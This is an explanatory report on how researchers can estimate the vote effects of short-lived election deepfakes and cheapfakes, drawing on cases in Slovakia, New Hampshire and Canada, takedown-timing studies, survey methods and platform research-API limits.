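# Measuring the lasting effect of short-lived synthetic media on voters

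## What is being measured, and why disappearance makes it hard

In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with a journalist. Both quickly denied it was authentic. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) recounts how commentators asked whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake.

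Any fake that reaches voters in the last days of a campaign raises the same two questions. How many votes does it change, and what evidence could show this when the fake may disappear before anyone has counted its audience or rebutted it?

*Synthetic media* is video, audio or images made or altered with AI. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A *cheapfake* deceives without AI, by ordinary means such as slowing down footage, using a lookalike or relabelling a clip of one event as another. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019). Usage varies, and the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a ruling by the US telecoms regulator on a faked call from President Biden, quotes a dictionary definition of "deepfake" that does not mention AI and would cover many cheapfakes. The distinction matters less when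 measuring effects on votes, because a slowed-down clip and a cloned voice raise the same measurement problems.

### How content disappears

*Short-lived content* is content that most people can no longer find hours or days after it appears. Some of it expires by design. An Instagram Story normally disappears after 24 hours, and a live stream ends when the broadcaster stops. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared what users see with what Meta and TikTok supply through their research APIs, the official interfaces that approved researchers use to query a platform's data. Neither interface supplied any Stories or live streams. Both run at least a day behind, and by then the content is gone.

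Platforms also take items down. TikTok reports that it removes fewer than 1% of videos in any quarter for breaking its rules, and that about 94% of those removals come within 24 hours of posting.

Finally, the poster can delete an item or make it private. Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues (2025) collected 743,588 TikTok posts about Germany's 2025 federal election for *PoliTok-DE*. When they looked for the posts again in June 2026, they could no longer retrieve 39.7% of them. Posters had withdrawn about two thirds of the missing posts, and TikTok had removed or restricted the rest. Platforms' transparency reports omit withdrawals by posters.

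But that 39.7% is a poor guide to the final days of a campaign. It covers sixteen months, so many of the posts may have disappeared long after people voted. It also misses posts that vanished within four days, because the team waited that long to collect each day's posts to allow for the research API's delay. Bekavac and Mayer covered a shorter period. They saved the posts that TikTok recommended to a research account between 8 January and 25 February 2025, then checked which were still up. On 4 March, nine days after the German election, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others.

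Anyone who studies only the posts still online risks *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions only from what remains. The missing posts are unlikely to be a random sample. Platforms remove posts they judge to break their rules, and people who post fakes have a reason to delete them once others start asking questions. An item can also disappear from one platform and stay on another. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reports in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that several platforms blocked or deleted the Slovak recording while Telegram left it up.

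Phone calls and private messages may leave no public trace. The faked Biden call went out two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024 and urged Democrats not to vote. The FCC could count the 9,581 calls only because it had subpoenaed records from the company whose equipment placed them. Some of those calls will have gone to answering machines, and the count does not measure how many people listened.

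Encrypted messaging is even harder to measure. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, point out that nobody, including WhatsApp, can fully track how a message travels. They used data donated by 3,500 users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, covering 5,953 groups. Their tool accepted only groups with more than five members, but most WhatsApp messages pass between two people or within small private groups, according to *Synopsis* (2025), a paper on studying encrypted messages. Even this unusually large collection would miss a fake sent from one relative to another.

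### What "lasting" means

A fake can have a lasting effect in any of three senses. Its effect on a voter may last until they vote. It may last for weeks afterwards, so that the voter still thinks worse of the candidate a month into the new parliament. Or the fake may change the election result, which stands for years even if no voter is still affected the next day.

Synthetic media can change whether someone votes without having a lasting effect on what they believe. If a call persuades someone to stay at home on election day and they learn the truth the next day, a survey the following month will find no effect on their beliefs, even though they did not vote.

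After Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, considered when courts should cancel election results. Its *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts*, issued the next month, allows cancellation only as a last resort in very exceptional circumstances. According to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025), the Commission reasoned that voters have to trust that their vote is final and that repeat elections may lower turnout. The Commission adds that violations in online campaigning are particularly hard to prove, and that a court's decision must set out the evidence precisely and may not rest on classified intelligence alone. Courts have more difficulty meeting that standard when the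 content has vanished.

An election result depends on opinion at the moment of voting, so timing matters a great deal. A fake that shifts opinion for 48 hours and then wears off completely could affect the result if voters hear it on the eve of the election, but not if they hear it two months earlier.

Real effects fade more gradually, but research on political advertising supports the same logic. In 2006 a team of political scientists persuaded the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry to let them randomly assign the week in which its television advertisements started in each of 18 media markets. They surveyed voters daily. J-PAL's summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran, but that they had essentially no effect (−0.17 points) on opinion the following week.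 The advertisements ran in January and the primary was in March, so any effect on opinion had worn off well before anyone could vote.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated the rate of this fading, or *decay*. They matched advertising data to surveys from the 2000 US presidential race and estimated that half of an advertisement's effect was gone in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was one to two days. At a steady half-life of four days, about 70% of an effect would be left after two days and practically none after two months. The steady rate is a simplification, because a small part of the presidential effect survived for at least six weeks. They also checked county voting returns and found that the short-lived effects carried over into votes, which makes a fake on election eve much more of a worry than if the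 effects had appeared only in surveys.

An early message can still matter if someone keeps repeating it, because continuous communication can sustain a short-term effect. A fake that appears once and vanishes isn't reinforced in this way. Its effect may also fade at a different rate from that of a campaign advertisement, because the advertisements in these studies came from open sponsors and ran many times.

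### What would have happened otherwise

To claim that a fake changed votes is to compare what voters did with what the same voters would have done if the fake had never circulated. Polls and vote counts can't directly measure the second outcome, called the *counterfactual*.

Comparing opinion before and after the item appeared does not isolate its effect, because the difference also reflects everything else that happened in between, including trends already under way. The best-known example does not involve a fake. On 28 October 2016, eleven days before the US presidential election, FBI director James Comey announced in a letter that the bureau was looking at new information about Hillary Clinton's emails. Clinton's lead shrank, and she lost. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017), a report by a committee of polling experts,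 examined the data. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AAPOR Report*, Kennedy said that the decline had definitely begun before the letter, and that whether the letter made it steeper was "not knowable with the data available to us." That was a heavily polled national race, and pollsters had eleven days left to measure a change. A fake that appears on the Thursday before a Saturday vote gives them almost no time to take a second reading, and an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would miss an effect of half a point even if they had time.

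Exit polls in Slovakia put Šimečka ahead of the eventual winner, Robert Fico. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so any effect of the recording was already in the answers. The gap between the polls and the count was therefore a polling error, though some commentators pointed to the polls as evidence that the recording had swayed voters. De Nadal and Jančárik attribute the error at least partly to distrustful Fico supporters who would not talk to pollsters.

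A before-and-after comparison lacks a group of similar voters whom the item did not reach. The Texas team had such a group because the order in which markets saw the advertisements was random. Nobody randomly assigns who sees a fake in a real campaign, and the people who come across one usually differ from those who do not, in their politics among other things.

### From exposure to votes

Without a comparison election, the remaining option is to estimate each step between the fake and the ballot separately, and then multiply:

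**votes moved = N × (1 − b) × a × d × (1 − c × k)**

- **N** is the number of voters exposed. *Exposure* here means distinct eligible voters who saw or heard the item, as opposed to its views, shares or likes.
- **b** is the share of them who had already voted, by post or at an early polling station.
- **a** is the average immediate change in the probability of voting for the target, the candidate whom the fake attacks or promotes.
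- **d** is the share of that change left at the time of voting.
- **c** is the share of those voters whom a *correction* reaches before they vote, meaning a fact-check, denial or other message that tells people the item is false.
- **k** is the share of the remaining effect that the correction removes.

N × (1 − b) is the number of people who can still change their vote. Multiplying by a gives the number of votes that would change if they all voted immediately, and d accounts for how much the effect fades before they actually vote. The last bracket removes the part of the effect that corrections undo.

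The result is the number of votes the target gained or lost, not the change in the margin. A supporter who stays home reduces the target's margin by one vote, while one who switches to the main rival reduces it by two. The formula also leaves out people who never encountered the fake but heard about it, or who reacted to how the candidates handled it.

Even N is uncertain. A fact-checker's figure of about 100,000 for the Slovak recording appears as "views" in Kőváry Sólymos's account and as people in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*. One person can account for several views, and some viewers cannot vote.

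Allen, Watts and Rand did this kind of arithmetic in 2024, when they estimated how 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook had affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. According to MIT Sloan, they predicted how persuasive each link was and combined this with the number of users who had viewed it. They estimated that vaccine-sceptical content reduced vaccination intentions 46 times more than misinformation flagged by fact-checkers, mainly because it reached more people. An estimate of votes rather than intentions also has to account for people who have already voted and the time left before the rest do.

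When content vanishes before anyone rebuts it, c is near zero. The last bracket is then close to one, so corrections make almost no difference, however effective they are (however large k is). But an item that is gone in six hours also stops gaining viewers. Disappearance therefore lowers both N and c, and which effect matters more depends on how fast the audience builds up. Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, followed 139 popular news articles on Twitter and found that the users most likely to believe a story also tended to see it earliest. In their simulations, measures to limit a false story's spread lost effectiveness quickly unless the platform took them within a few hours. If fakes behave the same way, removing one on the second day prevents fewer deceptions than the number of remaining views would suggest.

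The formula's own weakness is that it multiplies averages. Tokita and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the number of exposed users in each ideological group by the share of that group who believe the story, then adding up the results. In their illustration, 100 liberals and 100 conservatives see an article that 40% of liberals and 10% of conservatives believe. That makes 50 likely believers, and multiplying all 200 users by the average rate of 25% gives the same answer. If the audience is instead 20 liberals and 180 conservatives, the group-by-group sum falls to 26, but using the 25% average still gives 50.

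The same thing happens with votes if the people who see a fake most often are those whose votes it is least likely to change. An experiment on a cross-section of the public estimates *a* for the public as a whole, but the actual audience may be mostly committed partisans, who may well believe the fake but made up their minds long before seeing it. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in the 2016 US election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, which linked survey answers to the contents of respondents' Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, most of whom already backed Donald Trump, received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. It is safer to apply the whole formula to each group of voters separately and add up the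 results, which requires knowing who saw the item as well as how many did.

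## How many people see a fake before it is removed

Most people who see a social media post see it within hours after it is posted. The platform shows a new post to the poster's followers and to other users its ranking system selects, but newer posts soon replace it. How many voters see a fake therefore depends on whether anyone removes it in those first hours.

In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) measured how quickly tweets gained views, just after Twitter (now X) made view counts public. They checked the views of about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over eleven hours, and once more after a day. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to collect half of its first-day views. In a separate sample, only 5.5% of tweets saw their views grow by more than 50% between the first day and the third.

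News videos on YouTube gain views more slowly. In *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025), Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer tracked 48,406 of them from 75 countries, and the median video took six hours to reach half of its first-day views. *Toward Maximizing the Visibility of Content in Social Media Brand Pages* (2019) found that a typical post on a brand's Facebook page drew 34% of its reactions in the first hour and 84% within a day. The slowest estimate comes from *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020), where the median item took about three days to collect 95% of its views.

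### How much of the audience a removal misses

These figures are enough to work out roughly what a removal achieves. Pfeffer and colleagues found that many tweets follow a logarithmic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens:

**share of first-day views after t hours = ln(1 + at) ÷ ln(1 + 24a)**

The constant *a* sets how steeply the curve rises at first. It is about 12.2 for a curve that passes the halfway mark at 79.5 minutes, and one third for a curve that passes it at six hours. On the first curve, a tweet has 29% of its first-day views after 20 minutes, compared with about 27% in Pfeffer and colleagues' data, so the fit is decent.

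The table uses the 84% figure from Facebook brand pages to convert first-day views into total views. This is a loose assumption because the figure comes from reactions on a different platform. The last row is instead based on the assumption that new views fall off exponentially, with 95% of all views occurring within three days.

| Share of total views already received if removal comes after | 3 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
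|---|---|---|---|
| Median tweet | 54% | 74% | 84% |
| Median YouTube news video | 27% | 62% | 84% |
| Slow-building item | 12% | 39% | 63% |

Just before an election, the relevant measure is views before the polls close rather than total views, because later views can't change a vote. Suppose someone posts a fake 12 hours before the polls close and the platform removes it after three. By then it would have had 73% of the views it would have received before the polls closed had it stayed up, if its views follow the tweet curve, or 43% if they follow the YouTube curve. Three hours would be fast compared with the removals researchers have measured.

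### Removals on Facebook around 6 January 2021

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied Facebook in the weeks around the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook released no data on individual removals, so they inferred them. For an earlier study, they had been collecting the public posts of 2,551 US news publishers every day, with one crawl for new posts and another to update the engagement (reactions, comments and shares) on older ones. They counted a post as removed if it dropped out of the daily crawls or was missing when they looked again in September 2021. They found 10,811 such posts from between 14 December and 15 January.

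They then estimated how much engagement each removal had prevented by taking the average engagement curve of surviving posts from the same page and adding up the part after the removed post's last sighting.

Posts collected 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. In the baseline period, before 4 January, 3,843 posts disappeared, and the crawler last recorded the median one 21 hours after publication. Most of the expected engagement had already happened by then, and the removals prevented only about 21% of it. That is within the range the table implies for removal after a day. On 12 January Facebook seems to have begun applying new rules to older posts. In that period, removals more than 30 hours after posting prevented 0.6% of the expected engagement.

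Only 61 of the 3,843 baseline posts went viral, but they received 45% of the engagement. They also stayed up slightly longer than the others. In the hour before the median removal time, viral posts gained an average of 1,583 engagements each, compared with 7.5 for other posts.

The daily crawls cause errors in both directions. A post could have stayed up for almost a day after the last crawl that recorded it, in which case its removal prevented even less. But the crawls could miss posts that appeared and disappeared within a day, and they could not record anything Facebook blocked before publication, so the data leave out the fastest interventions. Goldstein and colleagues also could not see who removed a post. They infer that it was mostly Facebook, because the timing was similar across pages and the one publisher that confirmed deleting its own posts had deleted them much later.

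### Newer evidence on speed and views

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms now record their moderation decisions in a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the 2024 records of content that platforms classed as illegal. The expected delay between posting and removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. These delays are weak evidence of how long political fakes stay up, because platforms class more than 99% of what they moderate as a breach of their own rules rather than as illegal, and most of the YouTube cases concerned copyright.

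Truong and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 accounts and varied the average delay before removal. With an average delay of one day, removal reduced the number of people reached by only about 60%. Even that looks optimistic compared with the 21% reduction that Goldstein and colleagues estimated on Facebook, though their figure measures engagement rather than people reached. Platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after someone notifies them, so much of the real delay seems to come before anyone has noticed the content. A legal deadline that starts at notification does not shorten that earlier period.

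TikTok publishes how often removed videos were watched as well as how quickly it removed them. According to TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), the company removed 170,680 videos posted in the EU in the second half of 2025 for breaking its rules on edited and AI-generated media. It removed 92% of them before anyone had watched them, and 91% within 24 hours. Even so, EU users watched removed videos of this kind 513 million times.

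If all those views went to the roughly 14,200 videos that had any, each averaged about 36,000. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) found a mean of about 2,500 views per video in a complete one-hour sample. The comparison is rough, because TikTok counts videos by where the poster was and views by where the viewer was. But it fits the Facebook pattern, in which a small number of posts that get past moderation have most of the audience. TikTok's figures are even more uneven across countries. It removed similar numbers of such videos posted in Latvia (1,519) and Lithuania (1,727), but removed videos had been viewed 2,530 times in Latvia and almost nine million times in Lithuania.

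These figures don't isolate political deepfakes, because the same rules cover fake crisis footage and imitations of news outlets. Removal counts also don't measure how many fakes exist. TikTok (2025) reported under 25,000 for the previous half-year, and the increase could reflect more fakes, stricter enforcement or a change in what the company counts.

### Why views are not exposure

The day before Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025, a TikTok video spread rapidly in which Prime Minister Mark Carney seemed to announce that the government would phase out older cars. Its maker used a real speech from March and an AI voice-cloning tool, and labelled the result as AI-generated. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, an investigation published that June, reported that the original had over two million views before it was removed. Radio-Canada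 reported more than three million in one day.

The number of voters who saw the video is well below its view count. The count includes repeat views and may include automated accounts, and DFRLab found bot-like accounts active on X during the same campaign. Many TikTok users are also too young to vote. Viewers abroad probably account for the largest part of the difference, because Americans alarmed by the supposed policy helped the video to spread.

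Suppose, for illustration, that each viewer watched 1.5 times on average, that 40% of viewers were in Canada, and that 80% of those could vote. Three million views would then represent 640,000 voters. If each viewer instead watched twice and 20% were in Canada, the figure would be 240,000. Narrowing this range would take data that TikTok holds but the public view count doesn't include.

Counting only the original post's views would understate the audience, because it leaves out copies and posts that repeat the claim. DFRLab found four versions still on TikTok after the original was gone. It also found eighteen posts with the video on X, two of which had about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views. Two popular TikTok users repeated the claim without showing the footage, and their videos drew almost four million and 2.7 million views. Adding all these views together would count anyone who saw two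 versions twice.

But the two big posts on X date from 4 May, and at least the larger of the retellings from 5 May, a week after the vote. Perhaps a quarter of the roughly 13 million views on the largest items came early enough to affect anyone's ballot. A total taken in June would consist mostly of views from after the election.

Likes and shares are even poorer substitutes. An archived copy of the Carney video shows about 37,000 likes and 83,000 shares, so estimating its audience from likes would give a very different answer from estimating it from shares. Neither number includes people who watched without liking or sharing.

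### How reach is distributed

The Carney video was exceptional. To see what happens to an ordinary fake, researchers need a sample of fakes that were not chosen for their fame.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025 and ran them through a detector. They call every AI-generated image a deepfake, including logos and artwork, whereas this report calls these synthetic images. The detector flagged 5.9% of the images, and about half of those were non-political or harmless, such as memes. On X, flagged posts drew 0.5% of all views and politically harmful ones 0.1%, and flagged posts tended to get fewer views than other posts within every political leaning. The exception was realistic fabrications that could pass for news photographs, which were rarer but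 spread further than most of the other political categories.

The detector makes mistakes, but not enough to change this finding. In a test on 1,220 images from the same platforms, it caught 78% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. At those rates, about one in eight flagged images would be real, and the true share of synthetic images would be closer to 6.6%.

The sample's omissions are a bigger concern. It has no video, audio or TikTok posts, so it could not include the Carney deepfake, which was spreading in the same week. The copies that were widely viewed on X appeared after the collection had ended. Livernoche and colleagues also read the view counts six months later, when 13.8% of the flagged posts had been deleted. The rate for other posts was almost the same (13.0%), which suggests that deletion did not skew the comparison much, but one widely seen deleted post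 could change the view shares.

Two studies of the 2024 US election seem to contradict each other. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify about 2.5 million images in election-related posts. Of the images it could judge, GPT-4o labelled about 12% as AI-generated. Ten percent of the users who shared such images accounted for 80% of the sharing. This measures how much people post, and a prolific account with no followers adds many posts but hardly any exposure. The data also stop on 30 September, five weeks before the vote.

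In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2025) examined 231 confirmed deepfakes from May to December 2024. Those published in the week before a major campaign event averaged 3.6 million views, and the rest averaged 1.5 million. These averages are high because the items came from fact-checkers, an incident database and news alerts, and a fake usually has to spread before a journalist writes about it. The researchers also dropped 59 candidate items that were no longer online, which introduces survivorship bias. This bias weakens the otherwise reassuring finding that all six days with a statistically significant spike in new deepfakes fell in August, and none just before election day.

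A detector run over everything finds many fakes with small audiences, and a search through fact-checks finds a few with huge ones. A third design samples posts in proportion to how many people saw them. The fact-checking group Science Feedback and its partners did this in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that the misleading posts with AI-generated content had about 34 million views in total, 69% of them on TikTok. Most of the AI-made items on TikTok and YouTube were about health, so the result is better evidence about where synthetic media finds an audience than about elections.

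### Does small average reach mean small risk?

It is reasonable to conclude from the Canadian figures that deepfakes are a minor risk, at least in terms of the combined effect of all the synthetic images on X that week. If harmful ones get one view in a thousand, they would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to change many votes.

The conclusion can't be applied to a single fake. Imagine 10,000 fakes, of which 9,999 reach 100 people each and one reaches two million on the last evening. Neither the average audience of about 300 nor the fact that 99.99% of the fakes reach almost nobody helps us judge the one that spread. Even if each post has a low chance of spreading widely, the chance that at least one does so during an election may not be low. Livernoche and colleagues flagged about 9,500 posts on X in six days. If one in 2,000 spread widely, that would be about five in those six days.

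A fake posted by a small account can still reach a large audience on a short-video platform. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 248 million videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, with 4.7 million on Bilibili, where videos run longer. Views were more unevenly spread on Kuaishou, but ordinary users had a better chance of a hit there.

People who make fakes can't choose which ones will spread widely, and they face a trade-off over timing. A video that follows the YouTube curve and is posted three hours before the polls close will have had about a quarter of its views when voting ends. Posting it two days earlier lets more of its audience see it before then but leaves time for a denial. The prevalence studies are good evidence that most attempts fail, but they can't be used to measure how much damage a successful one does, which depends on who saw it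 and how it affected their opinion.

### Asking voters what they saw

Platforms' view counts can include repeat views and views by bots, foreigners and children. A pollster can avoid these problems and estimate how many people saw a particular fake by asking a random sample of eligible voters whether they saw it. This method also works for fakes spread through phone calls and private messages. If the pollster asks how each person intended to vote, researchers can apply the vote formula to each political group separately.

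Memory makes exposure hard to measure. Some people forget what they saw, and others claim to have seen things they never did, perhaps because the story sounds familiar. To measure these false claims, researchers add a *placebo* item, an invented story that resembles the real fake but never circulated, so anyone who remembers it is mistaken. When the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow did this after the 2016 US election, about 15% of their respondents recalled seeing the average fake headline and about 14% recalled the average placebo, so nearly all of the apparent exposure was false memory.

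The correction is short:

**s = (r − q) ÷ (m − q)**

Here *s* is the share of voters who saw the fake, *r* the share who say they did, *q* the share who say they saw the placebo, and *m* the share of real viewers who remember the fake. If 12% report the fake, 8% report the placebo, and every real viewer remembers, then 4.3% saw the fake. If only half of them remember, the estimate rises to 9.5%. Subtracting *q* from *r* tends to underestimate exposure because the placebo measures *q* but not *m*.

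The method also assumes that people who didn't see the fake are as likely to say they saw it as to say they saw the placebo. News coverage can break that assumption, because someone who read a fact-check about the fake may believe they saw the fake itself. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking within a day or two and by asking separately about the coverage.

Sample size is a harder problem to solve. Even the higher of the two illustrative figures for the Carney video, 640,000 voters, is about 2% of the Canadian electorate. If 8% of people falsely claim to have seen an item, exposure on that scale would produce a gap of two percentage points between the shares who report seeing the fake and the placebo. With 1,000 people answering about each item, the margin of error on that gap is about 2.5 points, so the survey could not distinguish 640,000 viewers from none.

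## What records remain after removal, and who can study them

TikTok has the data that would show how many Canadian voters watched the Carney deepfake. Outside researchers depend on what the company supplies or what someone saved before the video was removed, and a quick removal can leave them with neither.

Suppose someone posts a fake video of a candidate 40 hours before the polls open, and the platform removes it 12 hours later. The records a researcher can find after that depend on where the video appeared and who posted it.

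### What a 12-hour post leaves behind

The researcher would probably find nothing on TikTok. According to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions* for researchers, a new video can take up to 48 hours to become searchable through the research API. For this fake, that period would end a day and a half after the removal and eight hours after the polls opened. TikTok may index some videos sooner, so a researcher who ran the right search in the 12 hours before the removal might find it. But view counts can take up to ten days to update, so the number saved with the video could be far too low.

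Some videos never become searchable through TikTok's research API. TikTok's *Research API Codebook* limits the data to creators aged 18 or over and excludes videos from Canada. If a Canadian account posted another Carney deepfake, researchers could not find it through the API, however long it stayed up.

On Facebook and Instagram, whether researchers can find a post depends largely on the account that published it. They can search public posts in Meta's Content Library, on a website or through an API. Posts from new accounts may take up to four days to appear there, which for this fake would be as late as 56 hours after the polls opened. A new account is an obvious choice for someone who plans to abandon it. The library also excludes unverified Facebook profiles and personal Instagram accounts with fewer than 100 followers, but it has no follower minimum for Facebook pages or Instagram business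 and creator accounts.

If an established page posted the fake, the library might list it before it is removed. But Meta updates view counts only about once a day, so a post that lasts 12 hours may be gone before it has a view count.

Neither company's API would include an Instagram Story or a live stream. Meta added "highlights", the Stories that users pin to their profiles to keep them visible, to its library in November 2024, so Bekavac and Mayer seem to be wrong when they state that these are missing too. But a highlight appears there only after it has been up for more than 48 hours, so this fake would not be included.

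The platform probably keeps the video and its viewing logs for a while. Outside the company, copies are the records most likely to remain. *Content Persistence After Account Deletion*, ConductAtlas' summary of TikTok's terms, says that a video a user deletes can stay visible inside another user's post. A copy shows what was in the fake, but not how many people saw the original.

### Researchers have to delete their copies too

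A researcher who collected a fake through an official tool may not be allowed to keep it. Bekavac and Mayer report that TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever the API no longer returns. The interval used to be 15 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *TikTok's API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers*. Meta sends out lists of posts that are no longer valid, and researchers must certify that they have deleted those posts.

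The rules are stricter still in the computing environment that Meta runs for users of its API. Meta's *Data deletion* describes a monthly deletion of all query results and saved files except researchers' code and charts. Researchers can rerun their queries afterwards, but the results will not include posts that are no longer available. Anyone who collected posts there about the US midterms of 3 November 2026 had until the end of the month to analyse them.

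Meta exempts approved research on systemic risks in the European Union from the wipe. A team studying a fake in a French election can therefore keep results that a team studying the same kind of fake in Ohio would lose. The alternative is an environment hosted by the University of Michigan, which now charges a fee. *Coming to Terms with the Meta Content Library and Its Limitations* (Bruns, 2026) recounts that researchers there had to remove deleted posts every 180 days.

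### How much of a feed researchers can recover

Bekavac and Mayer measured how many of the posts recommended by Instagram and TikTok could later be found through the platforms' research APIs. They ran one automated test account on each platform, both set up as men over 18 in Switzerland. The Instagram account scrolled through the Explore feed from 16 July to 6 November 2024, around the US presidential election. The TikTok account scrolled through the For You feed in early 2025, around the German federal election. Each account followed political accounts, and a language model chose posts for it to like so that the platform would recommend similar ones. Software saved all of the more than 4,000 posts as they appeared. Between March and June 2025, they searched for those posts through the research APIs.

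The researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Most of the TikTok posts missing from the API were probably missing from TikTok as well, since about 18% of the TikTok posts were no longer available there on 17 February and 23% on 4 March.

The Instagram figure has more to do with Meta's follower minimum, and it is out of date. For much of the study period, researchers could get full data only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 50.65% of the posts came from such accounts. Meta lowered the minimum for viewing posts to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Only about 2.5% of the posts in the audit came from accounts with fewer than 100 followers, so researchers should now be able to view far more of that feed, except posts that have since disappeared. The 25,000 minimum still applies to downloads from unverified accounts.

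Between 32.5% and 42% of the posts that disappeared from TikTok had already passed 100,000 plays, and between 7% and 9.6% had passed a million, depending on the date of the check.

Even when researchers can retrieve a post, they get only part of the data attached to it. When Bekavac and Mayer opened an Instagram post in a browser, Instagram sent 236 fields of data with it, while Meta's API supplies 100. The missing fields include one called "gen_ai_detection_method" and another that seems to record whether Instagram made the post harder to share. If the fields record what their names suggest, researchers who rely on the API may be unable to tell whether Instagram identified a fake as AI-generated or slowed its spread.

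The audit used only one account per platform, so it can't show how much the losses vary between users. The two accounts covered different elections at different times, so the audit doesn't support ranking TikTok above Meta. It also covers only recommended posts, and its repeated checks can't show exactly when a post was removed.

On TikTok, 54% of political posts survived, against 79% of the rest. The instructions for the TikTok account required the language model to score how strongly each video supported Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and to give a zero to videos that opposed it. If the same scores decided which posts counted as political, the 54% mostly describes pro-AfD videos. The sample is also small, because only 9.7% of the TikTok feed was political. Even if half of the 4,000 posts came from TikTok, that would be about 200 political videos, and several may have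 vanished together when one account closed. The 25-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but it could easily be much smaller or larger in another election.

### What missing posts do to a study

Losing posts doesn't bias a study if fakes disappear at the same rate as everything else. The trouble starts when they disappear faster:

**apparent share of fakes = pf ÷ (pf + (1 − p)g)**

Here *p* is the true share of fakes among all posts, *f* the fraction of fakes still online and *g* the fraction of other posts still online. Suppose 10% of posts are fakes, and that 20% of the fakes and 60% of the other posts are still online. A researcher who studies only the posts still online will find that 3.6% are fakes. If *f* and *g* are equal, the share of fakes among the remaining posts equals *p*, even if most posts are gone. This may be roughly true of the AI-generated images on X from the Canadian election,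 which were deleted at almost the same rate as other images.

Survivorship bias could make estimates of reach too low or too high. A fake that many people see is more likely to be reported, so removals may take out the most widely seen fakes and make the remainder look harmless. But the fakes that stay online have also had more time to collect views, which pushes estimates up.

Deletion can even create a false trend. If people post 100 fakes a day for 30 days, and 2% of those still online disappear each day, a researcher who collects them on the last day will find about 56 from the first day and all 100 from the last. Fakes will seem to have nearly doubled as the election approached, although the number posted each day never changed. Researchers can avoid this by collecting each day's posts after the same short delay. A mandatory refresh undoes that precaution because it removes older posts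 that they had already saved.

A post can also be missing from a research tool for reasons unrelated to removal. In 2021 a team co-led by Damon McCoy of New York University found that thousands of Facebook posts from around the attack on the US Capitol were missing from CrowdTangle, the tool Facebook then offered for tracking public posts. The missing posts ranged from personal updates to incitement to violence. Laura Edelson, a team member, said in NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool* that researchers had assumed CrowdTangle gave them all the public content from the pages it indexed. Anyone who infers removals from gaps in a dataset, as Goldstein and colleagues did for the same weeks, has to consider whether the tool lost the posts.

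Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Content Library in 2024. Journalists can't apply to use the new tool, Bruns notes, although they are often the first to investigate a fake just before an election. Researchers at universities and non-profits can apply, but approval for platforms' research tools can take weeks or months, so they have to apply well before the campaign starts.

### The EU's record of removals

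When a large platform removes a fake in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to file an entry in the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened to the public in September 2023. The database will contain no record of a fake that the poster deletes first, because the platform has no decision to report.

An entry gives the type of content, the kind of restriction, the dates and the grounds for the platform's decision, which can be a law or the platform's own terms. It does not include the post, a link to it or the number of people who saw it. Article 24(5) of the DSA prohibits platforms from submitting personal data to the database, and a link to a post would usually identify whoever posted it.

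Finding the entry for a particular fake is practically impossible. A researcher could search for videos that TikTok removed on the right day, but many entries would fit. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion entries that eight platforms filed over eight months in 2024, more than six million a day.

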